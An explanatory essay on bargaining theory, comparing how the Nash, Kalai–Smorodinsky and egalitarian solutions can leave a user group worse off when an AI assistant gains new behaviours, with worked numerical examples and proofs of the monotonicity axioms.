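# Can a group lose when AI becomes more capable? What the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions guarantee

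## What does it mean for a group to lose when an AI system gains abilities?

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies parties who can all gain from an agreement but prefer different agreements. Its main tool is the bargaining solution, a rule that picks one outcome based on which agreements are possible and what each party gets if they don't agree. John Nash proposed the first such rule in 1950. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published a rival in 1975, and in 1977 Kalai justified a third, the egalitarian solution. When new agreements become possible and all the old ones remain, some, but not all, of these rules can leave a party with less than it had before.

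The same thing can happen with AI systems. Many people may use one system, and its developer has to choose a default behaviour for all of them. Each new ability gives the developer more behaviours to choose from. In *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, OpenAI conceded that on some questions of value and culture no single default will satisfy everyone. Personal settings reduce the conflict, but the default and the limits on what users may change still have to serve people who disagree.

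An assistant might answer medical and legal questions for two groups, where group A wants quick, direct advice and group B wants cautious advice with sources. Developers face this choice in practice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct the company intends for its model Claude, lists medical, legal and psychological advice among the areas where the company may issue extra guidance if Claude is "being overly conservative". Such a correction would please group A, but whether it would leave group B worse off depends on what else changes.

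### From behaviours to points on a graph

Here, a group means people who share preferences about how an AI system should behave and so count as one party to a bargain. This is a simplification, since people who agree about the system's sources may disagree about its tone.

Suppose the developer can build three behaviours. A blunt one is worth 10 to group A and 0 to group B, and a careful one is worth 0 to A and 10 to B. The third gives a short, direct answer followed by the reasons and sources, and is worth 8 to A and 6 to B. These numbers are utilities, which measure how good an outcome is for a group, here as the gain over having no agreement.

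The numbers are based on choices between gambles. B's 6 means that B would be just as content with the compromise for certain as with a 60 percent chance of the careful behaviour and a 40 percent chance of no agreement. A's 8 means that A would be just as content with the compromise as with an 80 percent chance of the blunt behaviour and a 20 percent chance of no agreement. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took this way of measuring from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. He pointed out that once "no cooperation" has the value zero, multiplying all of a person's utilities by any positive number does not change the preferences they represent. Giving both groups' favourites the value 10 is therefore a choice of units, and does not mean that A enjoys bluntness as much as B enjoys care.

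The disagreement point is what each group gets if nobody agrees on a shared behaviour, here (0, 0). For A and B, this might mean continuing to use search engines and pay professionals. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) uses a similar idea called the disagreement alternative, in which each person resorts to an outside option. With AI systems, the fallback is harder to define. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) treats groups of people who must share one predictive model as bargainers, and uses a crude baseline predictor, such as one that always guesses the average, as the disagreement point. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) observes that designers of learning systems have to specify a fallback but usually leave it implicit. All three solutions below measure gains from the disagreement point, so the compromise they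 produce is vague if that point is poorly defined.

The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that some available behaviour, or a random mixture of behaviours, can produce. If the assistant uses the compromise in half of all conversations and the careful behaviour in the other half, A expects (8 + 0)/2 = 4 and B expects (6 + 10)/2 = 8. On a graph with A's utility on one axis and B's on the other, (4, 8) lies midway between the two original points. Changing the proportions moves the outcome along the straight line that joins them. Because any mixture is allowed, the feasible set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, which makes it convex.

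Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates this with a couple who toss a coin between the park and the cinema. The example assumes that the parties can agree on a lottery and that each values it at the average value of its possible outcomes. The second assumption may not hold for an AI assistant, because a user who dislikes unpredictability as such would value a random mixture at less than the average. The set could then be non-convex, in which case, according to *Rational Bargaining* (2026), both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions violate a rationality condition that imposes no restriction when the set is convex. From here on, we assume that lotteries are available and that the groups value them at their average.

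The three behaviours, the disagreement point and all mixtures of them form a four-sided set S with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (8, 6) and (0, 10).

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no group can gain without another losing. In S the Pareto optimal outcomes form the outer boundary, which runs from (0, 10) down to (8, 6) and then steeply to (10, 0). The requirement rules out wasteful outcomes, such as mixing a useful behaviour with no agreement, but it settles almost nothing that A and B would argue about. Even (10, 0), where B is no better off than with no assistant, is Pareto optimal. Weak Pareto optimality requires only that the groups cannot all gain at once. In S the same points satisfy both versions.

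The last term to define is the ideal point, which lists the best outcome each group could get without pushing another below the disagreement point. In S it is (10, 10), because A gets 10 from the blunt behaviour and B gets 10 from the careful one. No single behaviour gives both groups 10, so the ideal point lies outside the set. Requiring that no other group be pushed below the disagreement point is standard but not universal. Han and colleagues take each group's best outcome over all available predictors, regardless of how the other groups fare. The two definitions agree in S because no behaviour leaves anyone below zero.

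### Three rules and their choices from S

Write *u* for an outcome, *d* for the disagreement point and *a* for the ideal point, with a subscript for the group. Each solution looks only at feasible outcomes that leave every group at or above its disagreement utility, and maximises a different quantity:

$$\text{Nash:}\quad (u_A-d_A)\times(u_B-d_B)$$

$$\text{Kalai–Smorodinsky:}\quad \min\left(\frac{u_A-d_A}{a_A-d_A},\ \frac{u_B-d_B}{a_B-d_B}\right)$$

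$$\text{Egalitarian:}\quad \min\left(u_A-d_A,\ u_B-d_B\right)$$

The Nash solution maximises the product of the groups' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every group the same fraction of its largest possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. The egalitarian solution gives every group the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. With more than two groups, the product or the minimum runs over all of them, which adds complications.

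The Nash solution is the corner (8, 6), where the product of the two utilities is 48. Along the boundary from (0, 10) to (8, 6), B gives up half a unit for each unit A gains, so if A has *x*, B has 10 − *x*/2. The product *x*(10 − *x*/2) would peak at *x* = 10, but this line ends at *x* = 8, so the product rises all the way to the corner. Beyond the corner, B gives up three units for each unit A gains, so B has 30 − 3*x* and the product falls as *x* increases.

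The Nash solution stays at the corner because a small move in either direction would lower the product. A small move raises the product only when the winner's percentage gain exceeds the loser's percentage loss. A move towards B takes two units from A for each unit that B gains, which is a loss of 25 percent of A's 8 and a gain of about 17 percent of B's 6. A move towards A takes three units from B for each unit that A gains, which is a loss of 50 percent for B and a gain of 12.5 percent for A.

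The gains under this rule can be quite unequal. In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5. A unit of Bill's utility need not equal a unit of Jack's, so these numbers don't show that Bill benefits more.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each group the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In S that gain is 10 for both groups, so equal fractions mean equal utilities. Setting *x* = 10 − *x*/2 gives *x* = 20/3, so the solution is (6.67, 6.67), two thirds of the maximum for each group. The developer could produce this outcome by using the compromise in five conversations out of six and the careful behaviour in the sixth. The egalitarian solution equalises gains directly and picks the same point. The two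 solutions agree because the units give both groups a best outcome of 10.

So A does better under the Nash solution, getting 8 instead of 6.67, and B does better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, getting 6.67 instead of 6. Kıbrıs explains that each solution is the only rule that satisfies a particular list of conditions, or axioms. These lists conflict, so the solutions can differ without any of them being a miscalculation.

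The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions satisfy the axiom of scale invariance, which means that the chosen outcome does not depend on the units used to measure each group's utility. The egalitarian solution does not satisfy it, because it treats a unit of A's gain as comparable with a unit of B's. Garrido-Merchán also lists the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as not scale invariant, but that is an error. Doubling all of A's utilities doubles both A's gain and A's largest possible gain, so the ratio between them does not change.

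### What laboratories actually do

As far as public documents show, no AI laboratory chooses its models' behaviour by an explicit bargain between groups. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how OpenAI revises its public statement of intended model behaviour. Any employee can comment or propose a change, and people from many departments approve the final text. New capabilities are a regular reason for updates, as when the company added rules for autonomous agents. Public opinion is advisory. After surveying people on how they ranked sample answers, OpenAI compared the rankings with the existing text, sent proposed changes through internal review, adopted some, and deferred or set aside others. Neither the account of the revision process nor that of the survey mentions a disagreement point or a formula for weighing one group's gain against another's.

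The bargaining solutions are still useful in two ways, which roughly match Kıbrıs's distinction between reading a rule as a recommendation and reading it as a description. As a recommendation, a solution gives outsiders a standard for judging a developer's choice, however the developer made it. This reading fits, for example, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which proposes that AI systems follow principles that people with different values could endorse through a fair process.

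The descriptive use arises because a developer can apply a bargaining rule when training an AI system, even if nobody has negotiated. Training usually pushes a single number up or down, so a developer with several aims has to combine them into one, and the three formulas above are three ways of doing so. Han and colleagues show that some existing training objectives match a bargaining solution. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes experiments with a method that trains language models using Nash bargaining weights, although the bargainers there are training objectives, not groups of people.

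### What counts as a loss

Now suppose the assistant learns to do something new, such as checking sources fast enough to put them in a quick answer. The developer can add a behaviour that was out of reach before, along with every mixture of it with the old ones. Nothing disappears, so S lies wholly inside the new, larger set, which one can call S′. The groups' preferences and the disagreement point stay the same. The developer then applies the same rule as before to S′. A group loses if its utility at the new choice is lower than its utility at the old one. For group B and a rule *f*, that is:

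$$f_B(S') < f_B(S)$$

The old outcome is still available in S′, because the developer could have left the assistant exactly as it was. If B loses, it is because the rule selected a different outcome, not because the technology made the loss unavoidable.

Losing is easily confused with two other complaints, gaining less than another group and being worse off than with no agreement. As an invented example, suppose the rule first chose (8, 6). If it then chose (12, 6.5), B would gain half a unit while A gained four. B might resent this, but it would not have lost. If the rule instead chose (11, 5), B would lose one unit, though it would still be five units better off than with no agreement. At (20, −1), B would be worse off than if the shared assistant did not exist.

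None of the three solutions can produce that last result, because each considers only outcomes at or above the disagreement point. Other rules lack this safeguard. For example, maximising the plain sum of utilities would select (20, −1), which totals 19, over (8, 6), which totals 14. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that economists do not usually count the sum as a bargaining solution for this reason. But the safeguard does little for a group whose position has improved over the years, since B could fall from 6 to 1 and still be above its fallback.

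The complaints also require different comparisons. We can tell whether B lost by comparing B's new outcome with B's old one on B's own scale, and the answer is the same in any units. To tell whether A gained more than B, we would have to compare A's units with B's, which we can't do from the utilities alone.

A group that expects to lose in this sense has a reason to oppose the new ability, even though it would rather have the shared assistant than none. The axioms that rule out some or all of these losses are called monotonicity axioms, and the three solutions satisfy different ones.

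## How can the Nash solution take something from a group when options are added?

Suppose faster source-checking lets the developer build a fourth behaviour, a fully sourced answer with a short summary at the top. It is worth 5 to group A and 10 to group B, the same as the careful behaviour gives B. The enlarged set T contains everything in S, the new point (5, 10), and all mixtures of these. The best outcome is still 10 for A, from the blunt behaviour, and 10 for B. Yet the Nash solution moves from (8, 6) to (6.25, 8.33), so A loses 1.75 units.

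### Why the choice moves

The outer boundary of T runs level from (0, 10) to (5, 10), slopes down to (8, 6) and then drops steeply to (10, 0). Along the level stretch, the product of the two utilities rises from 0 to 50. Along the steep one it falls from 48 to 0, as it did in S. That leaves the stretch between (5, 10) and (8, 6), where B gives up four units for every three that A gains. If A has *x*, B has

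$$10-\tfrac{4}{3}(x-5)=\tfrac{50}{3}-\tfrac{4}{3}x$$

The product *x*(50/3 − 4*x*/3) peaks where 50/3 − 8*x*/3 = 0, so A gets *x* = 6.25 and B gets about 8.33. The product is then about 52.1, compared with 48 at the old compromise and 50 if the developer used only the new behaviour. The developer would produce this outcome by using the new behaviour in seven out of twelve conversations and the old compromise in the other five.

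A loses because the new behaviour lets B gain more for each unit A gives up. In S, raising B by one unit from (8, 6) means a 25 percent loss for A and a 17 percent gain for B. In T, A loses only three quarters of a unit, or about 9 percent, for the same gain to B. The exchange now raises the product, so the solution shifts towards B. As A's share falls and B's rises, each further unit for B is a larger percentage loss for A and a smaller percentage gain for B. The shift stops at (6.25, 8.33), where both percentages are 12.

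*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) calls an outcome with this balance proportionally fair, meaning that moving to any other feasible outcome produces percentage changes that add up to zero or less. Engineers use the same standard to share network capacity. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) analyses algorithms that settle at a proportionally fair division.

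A could reasonably object that T offers it better terms than S did. When B gets 8.33, A could get at most 3.33 in S but can get 6.25 in T, and A's maximum hasn't fallen at any other level of B's utility. A ends up with less only because the Nash solution now picks a higher utility for B. The Nash solution therefore violates restricted monotonicity, which requires that no group lose when the set grows and every group's best outcome stays the same. This is the weakest of the monotonicity axioms that Kıbrıs discusses.

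The same effect occurs with other numbers. In *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017) draw a set in which the Nash solution gives both players 0.7. When the set grows, the solution gives one player 0.8 and the other 0.65. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed their alternative in response to cases of this kind, in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*.

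### What Nash's axioms guarantee

The Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies four axioms: Pareto optimality (Nash required only the weak version), scale invariance, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Symmetry requires that both groups gain the same amount if swapping them would leave the problem unchanged. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the solution stay the same when options other than the solution are removed.

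Nash defended the last axiom with a thought experiment. Two people think some outcome would be a fair bargain if all of T were available. They should then be willing to promise each other not to pursue anything outside a smaller set that contains this outcome. The promise puts them in the same position as two people who only ever had the smaller set, so the same bargain should be fair for the smaller set too.

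The axiom is about removing options, but it also limits how the choice can change when options are added. If the choice from the larger set was already possible in the smaller set, it must have been the choice there too. So when the set grows, the choice either stays the same or moves to an outcome that was not possible before. The point (6.25, 8.33) is new, because in S the most B could get with A at 6.25 was about 6.9.

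Suppose the developer had instead added a behaviour worth (9, 4) to S. This is also new, since B could previously get at most 3 when A got 9. But its product is 36, and no mixture of it with the old behaviours has a product above 48, so the choice stays at (8, 6). Under the Nash solution, a new ability can hurt a group only if it makes possible the outcome that the rule then selects. Independence does not limit how much the group loses when the choice does move.

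The independence axiom has been controversial for decades. Kapeller and Steinerberger trace the criticism to a 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, and quote the economist William Thomson's view that the profession probably adopted the Nash solution because it is easy to calculate. But rejecting independence does not rule out the Nash solution, since other axioms also lead to it. Anbarci (1991) replaced independence with a monotonicity condition restricted to certain "balanced" expansions and again obtained the Nash solution. de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, instead required that a reasonable agreement remain reasonable if the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it, and that each party receive a minimum share.

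### A floor under every group

This minimum share limits what a group can lose. Set the disagreement point to zero, and write *N*ᵢ for group *i*'s gain at the Nash solution and *x*ᵢ for its gain at any other feasible outcome. Suppose the developer moves a small share *t* of conversations from the Nash solution to the other outcome. Each group's gain is then multiplied by 1 + *t*(*x*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ − 1). When *t* is very small, the product of all the gains is multiplied by approximately

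$$1+t\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i}{N_i}-1\right)$$

If the sum were positive, this small move would raise the product, which is impossible because the product is already at its maximum. So for *n* groups, every feasible outcome satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i}{N_i}\le n$$

In his original proof for two parties, Nash chose units in which the solution is (1, 1) and observed that no feasible outcome can then total more than 2. *Harm Ratio* (2024) states the result for any number of parties. In T, the old choice (8, 6) totals 8/6.25 + 6/8.33 = 1.28 + 0.72 = 2 in Nash's units, which is the limit.

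Now let the other outcome be group *i*'s best one, worth *a*ᵢ to it. By definition this outcome leaves no other group below the disagreement point, so none of the other terms in the sum is negative. The group's own term *a*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ can therefore be at most *n*, which means that

$$N_i\ge\frac{a_i}{n}$$

Each of *n* groups thus gets at least 1/*n* of its best possible gain. Adding options can raise a group's best possible gain but cannot lower it, because the old options are still available, so this guaranteed minimum never falls. In S and T the minimum is 5 for both groups, so A could lose a little with each of a hundred new abilities but would never drop below 5.

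The guarantee holds only if the preferences, the disagreement point and the number of groups stay the same, and if the developer can mix behaviours. Suppose the developer had to choose between two behaviours worth (10, 1) and (1, 11) and could not alternate between them. The products are 10 and 11, so the rule would select the second and leave A with a tenth of its best outcome.

De Clippel's more generous version of the minimum share requires that each group get at least what it would expect if a fair lottery picked one group to dictate the outcome. He proves that the Nash solution meets this standard if the boundary has no level stretches, but T's boundary has one. B is indifferent between the careful behaviour and the new one, so if B won a coin toss it might pick the new one, which is worth 5 to A. A would then expect (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 from the toss, more than the 6.25 it gets from the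 Nash solution, so A is certain only of the floor of 5.

### How large a loss can be

The Nash solution gives each of *n* groups at least 1/*n* of its best outcome. Adding options can't lower that best outcome, so with two groups, neither can lose more than half of what it has. The loss can come very close to half. Suppose that A can have at most 1 and B at most 0.1, and that one behaviour gives them both their maximum. The Nash solution is (1, 0.1). Now add a behaviour worth (0, 10). Between these two points, B has 10 − 9.9*x* when A has *x*, and the product of their gains is largest at *x* = 10/19.8, or about 0.505. A loses almost half of its gain, while B goes from 0.1 to 5.

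A loss this large is possible only because B gains so much. If we apply the inequality above to the old choice, we get

$$\frac{\text{A's old gain}}{\text{A's new gain}}+\frac{\text{B's old gain}}{\text{B's new gain}}\le 2$$

If A loses 22 percent, as in the move from S to T, the first ratio is 1.28, so the second can be at most 0.72 and B must gain at least 39 percent. B gains exactly that much. In the extreme example, B's gain has to grow about fiftyfold.

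The same inequality gives a tighter limit when neither group's best outcome changes. B then starts with at least half of its best outcome and ends with at most all of it, so the second ratio is at least 0.5 and the first is at most 1.5. A can therefore lose at most a third. For example, suppose blunt and careful behaviours are still worth (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the best compromise is at first worth (10, 5). If the developer then adds a compromise worth (6.67, 10), A loses exactly a third.

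The floor drops sharply as the number of groups grows. With three groups, each is guaranteed at least a third of its best outcome, but with a hundred, only 1 percent. Each group's guarantee therefore depends on how a developer divides its users into groups.

### Growth that harms nobody

Some kinds of growth never cause a loss under the Nash solution. If a new ability makes every outcome 50 percent better for both groups, S keeps its shape and the choice moves from (8, 6) to (12, 9).

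Growth that multiplies only one group's gains is also harmless. Suppose better accuracy doubles the value of every behaviour to B and makes no difference to A. The corners (8, 6) and (0, 10) become (8, 12) and (0, 20), and the Nash solution moves from (8, 6) to (8, 12). A still gets 8, and B gets the whole improvement. This follows from scale invariance, because the new set is just S with B's utility measured in units half as large. More generally, nobody loses if each group's gains are multiplied by its own factor of at least one.

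The new behaviour in T did not have this effect. It raised the most B could have from 7.5 to 10 when A had 5, but did not change B's best outcome or what B could have when A had 8. Uneven improvements like this change the rate at which one group's gain can be exchanged for the other's, and that rate determines where the Nash solution lies.

### Should a group accept such a loss?

The obvious argument for accepting the loss is the plea that the economist Shiran Rachmilevitch imagines a bargainer making: "it will only cost you a little but will help me a lot". The Nash solution measures both the loss and the help as percentages of each group's gain, so nobody has to decide how a unit of A's utility compares with a unit of B's. According to *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), when such comparisons are impossible, maximising the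 product is the only way to rank outcomes that satisfies a Pareto condition and a version of independence. But the percentages depend on the disagreement point. B's fiftyfold gain in the extreme example is so large because B started only 0.1 above its fallback, and a slightly different estimate of that fallback would change the figure greatly.

Another argument considers the two groups together. In *Tempered Utilitarianism, Tempered Egalitarianism, and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, Rachmilevitch (2015) considered two guarantees for when options are added: that the total gain never falls, and that the smaller gain never falls. He showed that a rule cannot guarantee either if it gives everyone at least the lottery share and selects the ideal point whenever it is feasible. He therefore proposed a weaker condition, which he later named egalitarian–utilitarian monotonicity. If adding options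 lowers either the total or the smaller gain, it must raise the other.

For two groups, the Nash solution satisfies this condition. If the smaller gain is *m* and the total is *s*, the product of the gains is *m*(*s* − *m*). Since *m* is at most half of *s*, the product falls if either number falls and the other does not rise. But the product cannot fall when options are added, because the old choice is still available. From S to T, the smaller gain rises from 6 to 6.25 and the total from 14 to 14.58. Totals depend on the units chosen, but the result holds in any units because changing them does not change which outcome the Nash solution selects. The Nash solution is the only two-party rule that satisfies the condition, is scale invariant and selects the ideal point whenever it is feasible.

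This may not persuade A, whose loss is the same whatever happens to the total. A developer can also guarantee each group a minimum without using the Nash solution. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, describe a rule that gives each party 1/*n* of its best outcome, divides what remains equally, and satisfies restricted monotonicity. Under this rule, A would not have lost in the move from S to T. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists Nash bargaining among the methods researchers have proposed for combining different groups' preferences, and warns that the results depend strongly on the formula chosen.

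With three groups, the argument from the total and the smallest gain fails. Suppose one behaviour, worth (5.4, 1.1, 1.1), gives every group its best outcome, so the Nash solution selects it. New abilities then let the developer give 12 units to the first group alone, 6 to the second alone, 3 to the third alone, or any mixture of these. The old behaviour is one such mixture, so it is still available. The Nash solution now gives each group a third of its new maximum, which is (4, 2, 1). The total falls from 7.6 to 7 and the smallest gain from 1.1 to 1, but the product rises from about 6.5 to 8 because the second group's gain nearly doubles. The total and the smaller gain determine the product for two groups, but for three it also depends on how the rest is divided, so it can rise while both of the other measures fall. Rachmilevitch proved that no scale-invariant rule that selects the ideal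 point whenever it is feasible can avoid this problem for three or more parties.

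## When does the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution protect a group?

Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* restates Kalai and Smorodinsky's 1975 complaint against the Nash solution. Suppose the feasible set grows so that, for any payoff to one party, the most the other can get is at least as high as before. The Nash solution can still give that other party less, as it does to A in the move from S to T.

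Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with an axiom called individual monotonicity. To state it for group A, write *g*_A(*u*_B) for the most A can get when B gets *u*_B. If the set grows from S to S′, the axiom requires that:

$$\text{if } a_B(S)=a_B(S')\ \text{ and }\ g_A^{S}(u_B)\le g_A^{S'}(u_B)\ \text{ for every } u_B,\ \text{ then } f_A(S)\le f_A(S')$$

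The same must hold with A and B swapped. The inequality for *g* expresses the complaint. The equation before it requires B's best outcome to stay the same, and the guarantee fails without this condition. In Kıbrıs's simpler version of the axiom, A must not lose if S′ contains S and B's best outcome has not changed. The two versions agree for all the sets used here.

Individual monotonicity protects a group when no other group's best outcome changes, even if the group's own best outcome rises. Restricted monotonicity is weaker because it protects groups only when nobody's best outcome changes.

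From S to T, the best outcome stays at 10 for both groups, so under either axiom neither group may lose. Because their best outcomes are equal, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both groups the same utility. On T's boundary between (5, 10) and (8, 6), the utilities are equal when *x* = 50/3 − 4*x*/3, which gives *x* = 50/7. The choice moves from (6.67, 6.67) to (7.14, 7.14), so both groups gain. The developer would use the old compromise in five out of seven conversations and the short sourced answer in the other two.

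The axioms rule out losses, but they don't guarantee anyone a gain. In Kapeller and Steinerberger's example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at (0.7, 0.7) when the feasible set grows only in a region that the rule does not select from.

### The theorem and its proof

For two groups, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. The short proof also shows when the solution no longer protects a group.

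To see that the solution satisfies individual monotonicity, suppose the set grows, B's best outcome stays the same, and A loses. A's best outcome is at least as good as before, so A now gets a smaller fraction of it. The solution gives B the same fraction as A, and B's best outcome is unchanged, so B loses too. But the old choice is still available and would give both groups more, so the new choice cannot be the solution.

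We still have to show that no other rule satisfies the four axioms. Take any rule that does, and consider the set with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (7.14, 7.14) and (0, 10). This set stays the same if A and B swap places, so symmetry requires equal utilities, and Pareto optimality then requires (7.14, 7.14). T contains this set and has the same best outcome for each group, so by monotonicity each group gets at least 7.14 in T. No outcome in T gives one group more than 7.14 without giving the other less than 7.14, so the rule must choose (7.14, 7.14) there too.

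The argument works for any set in which both groups have the same best outcome. If their best outcomes differ, scale invariance lets us change the units until they match, apply the argument, and change back.

The proof uses monotonicity only to compare two sets with the same best outcomes, so restricted monotonicity is enough. Roth's *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* states the theorem in this form and notes that the 1975 paper assumed more than necessary. With two groups, then, any rule that satisfies the other three axioms and restricted monotonicity also satisfies the stronger version. Roth proves that the theorem does not extend to three or more groups. He also credits the rule to Howard Raiffa, who suggested it in 1953 for an impartial arbiter to use in settling disputes.

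Rachmilevitch reports a result by Anbarci, who replaced Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance with a single requirement about four-cornered sets. If the regions on either side of the middle corner have equal areas, the rule must choose that corner. One can read the equal areas as equal concessions by the two parties. This requirement, together with individual monotonicity, again leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

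### What happens when B gets a new best outcome

Now suppose the assistant learns to work on a question for an hour and return a full review of the evidence. The review is worth 20 to B and nothing to A, who wanted a quick answer. B is indifferent between the old careful behaviour and a lottery with a 50% chance of the full review and a 50% chance of no agreement. Adding this behaviour to T, along with all the mixtures it allows, gives a larger set U.

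The boundary of U runs straight from (0, 20) to (8, 6) and then down to (10, 0). The short sourced answer, worth (5, 10), is no longer on the boundary, because mixing the full review with the old compromise can give A the same 5 units and B 11.25.

The ideal point is now (10, 20), so equal fractions mean B must get twice as much as A. On the long stretch of the boundary, B gets 20 − 1.75*x* when A gets *x*. Setting this equal to 2*x* gives *x* = 5.33, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (5.33, 10.67). The developer would use the old compromise in two-thirds of conversations and the full review in the rest.

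| Feasible set | Ideal point | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | (10, 10) | (8, 6) | (6.67, 6.67) |
| T | (10, 10) | (6.25, 8.33) | (7.14, 7.14) |
| U | (10, 20) | (5.71, 10) | (5.33, 10.67) |

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A loses 1.81 units between T and U, about a quarter of what it had in T, and ends up with less than the 6.67 it had in S. Under the Nash solution, A loses only 0.54 units. A is better off under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution than under the Nash solution in T, but worse off in U.

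This is consistent with individual monotonicity, which protects A only while B's best outcome stays the same. Each group gets 71 percent of its best outcome in T but only 53 percent in U. A's best outcome is still 10, so A loses. B's best outcome has doubled, so B gains even though its fraction is smaller. The proof that A can't lose doesn't apply here, because it relies on B also losing whenever the fraction falls.

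We can also see this through scale invariance, which lets us measure B's utility in units that make the full review worth 10. The old compromise is then worth 3 to B instead of 6. It is as useful to B as before, but it now falls further short of the best B could have. The rule makes up part of that shortfall by reducing A's utility.

There is a limit to how far A can fall. If the developer used each of *n* groups' favourite behaviours in 1/*n* of conversations, every group would get at least 1/*n* of its best outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, so for every group

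$$K_i\ge\frac{a_i}{n}$$

where *K*ᵢ is group *i*'s gain. This is the same floor as under the Nash solution. Economists call the condition midpoint domination. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives "proportional fairness" as another name for it, but it is a weaker requirement than the balance of percentage gains and losses that engineers call by that name.

With two groups, the largest possible loss is also the same under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. In the earlier example where A loses almost half of its gain under the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves A with about 0.503, slightly less than the Nash solution's 0.505. When neither group's best outcome changes, however, a group can lose up to a third of its gain under the Nash solution but nothing under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

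### Losing to a behaviour that nobody uses

In U, the developer uses the behaviour that harms A so much. But under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A can lose even because of a behaviour that the developer never uses.

Suppose the developer adds a slightly more thorough version of the careful behaviour, worth (0, 12), to T instead of the full review. B's largest possible gain is now 1.2 times A's, so B must get 1.2 times as much as A. The choice moves from (7.14, 7.14) to about (6.58, 7.89). This outcome was already available in T as a mixture of the old compromise and the short sourced answer. The more thorough behaviour changes the result only by raising B's largest possible gain.

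The Nash solution would stay at (6.25, 8.33), because no mixture involving the new behaviour has a larger product. Independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out a loss of this kind, but Kalai and Smorodinsky dropped that axiom, so their solution allows one.

People who find the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fairer than Nash's usually think B is entitled to more because it could, in principle, have had something better. Treutlein disagrees, and thinks fairness between two parties means dividing the gains equally or according to their power.

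The rule gives the groups awkward incentives. A has a reason to oppose research into behaviours that would suit only B, even if the developer promises never to deploy them. B has a reason to exaggerate how much it would value them. If the more thorough behaviour is worth 12 to B, but B convinces the developer that it is worth 20, A gets 5.33 instead of 6.58. Kıbrıs describes a related problem with both rules, which is that when two parties divide something, each can gain by pretending to be less averse to risk than it is. For B, this could mean claiming to prefer a gamble on its favourite behaviour to a certain compromise.

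### Which new abilities are safe?

The guarantee covers abilities that create better compromises without improving anyone's favourite behaviour. The ability to give a short sourced answer was of this kind, and both groups gained from it.

An ability that improves only B's best outcome cannot hurt B, but it can hurt A, as in U. If it improves both groups' best outcomes, either group can lose, but not both, because the old choice is still available. Suppose the developer adds the full review and also makes the blunt behaviour faster, so that it is worth 11 to A instead of 10. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is then about (5.61, 10.19), so A still loses compared with T, even though its best outcome has improved.

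Real abilities are unlikely to fall neatly on one side of this distinction. Faster source-checking makes a short sourced answer possible, but it would probably improve the careful behaviour too. Suppose the developer starts from S, adds the short sourced answer, and at the same time raises the value of the careful behaviour to B from 10 to *b*. For values of *b* up to about 16.7, A's utility under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is

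$$\frac{500}{40+3b}$$

If *b* stays at 10, the better compromise raises what A gets from 6.67 in S to 7.14. If *b* rises to 12, A gets 6.58, slightly less than in S. A gains only if *b* is below about 11.67, so an improvement of 17 percent or more in B's favourite cancels the benefit of the better compromise.

This makes the guarantee hard to rely on for a general-purpose assistant, where one improvement in speed or reasoning can affect many behaviours at once. Relying on it also gets harder as the number of groups grows. In Treutlein's statement of individual monotonicity, which covers any number of parties, a group is protected only if the best outcomes of all the other groups stay the same. If there are a hundred groups and a new ability gives just one of them a new best outcome, the guarantee no longer covers the other ninety-nine, though they might still gain.

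### A common overstatement

Some descriptions of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leave out the condition about best outcomes. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies AI systems that fail to cooperate because their developers trained them to follow different standards for a good agreement. A table in its appendix lists the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, one such standard, as resource monotonic without qualification. The paper defines this to mean that if the payoff for any policy profile increases, no agent should be worse off. A policy profile specifies how every agent behaves, so it corresponds to one of the assistant's behaviours here.

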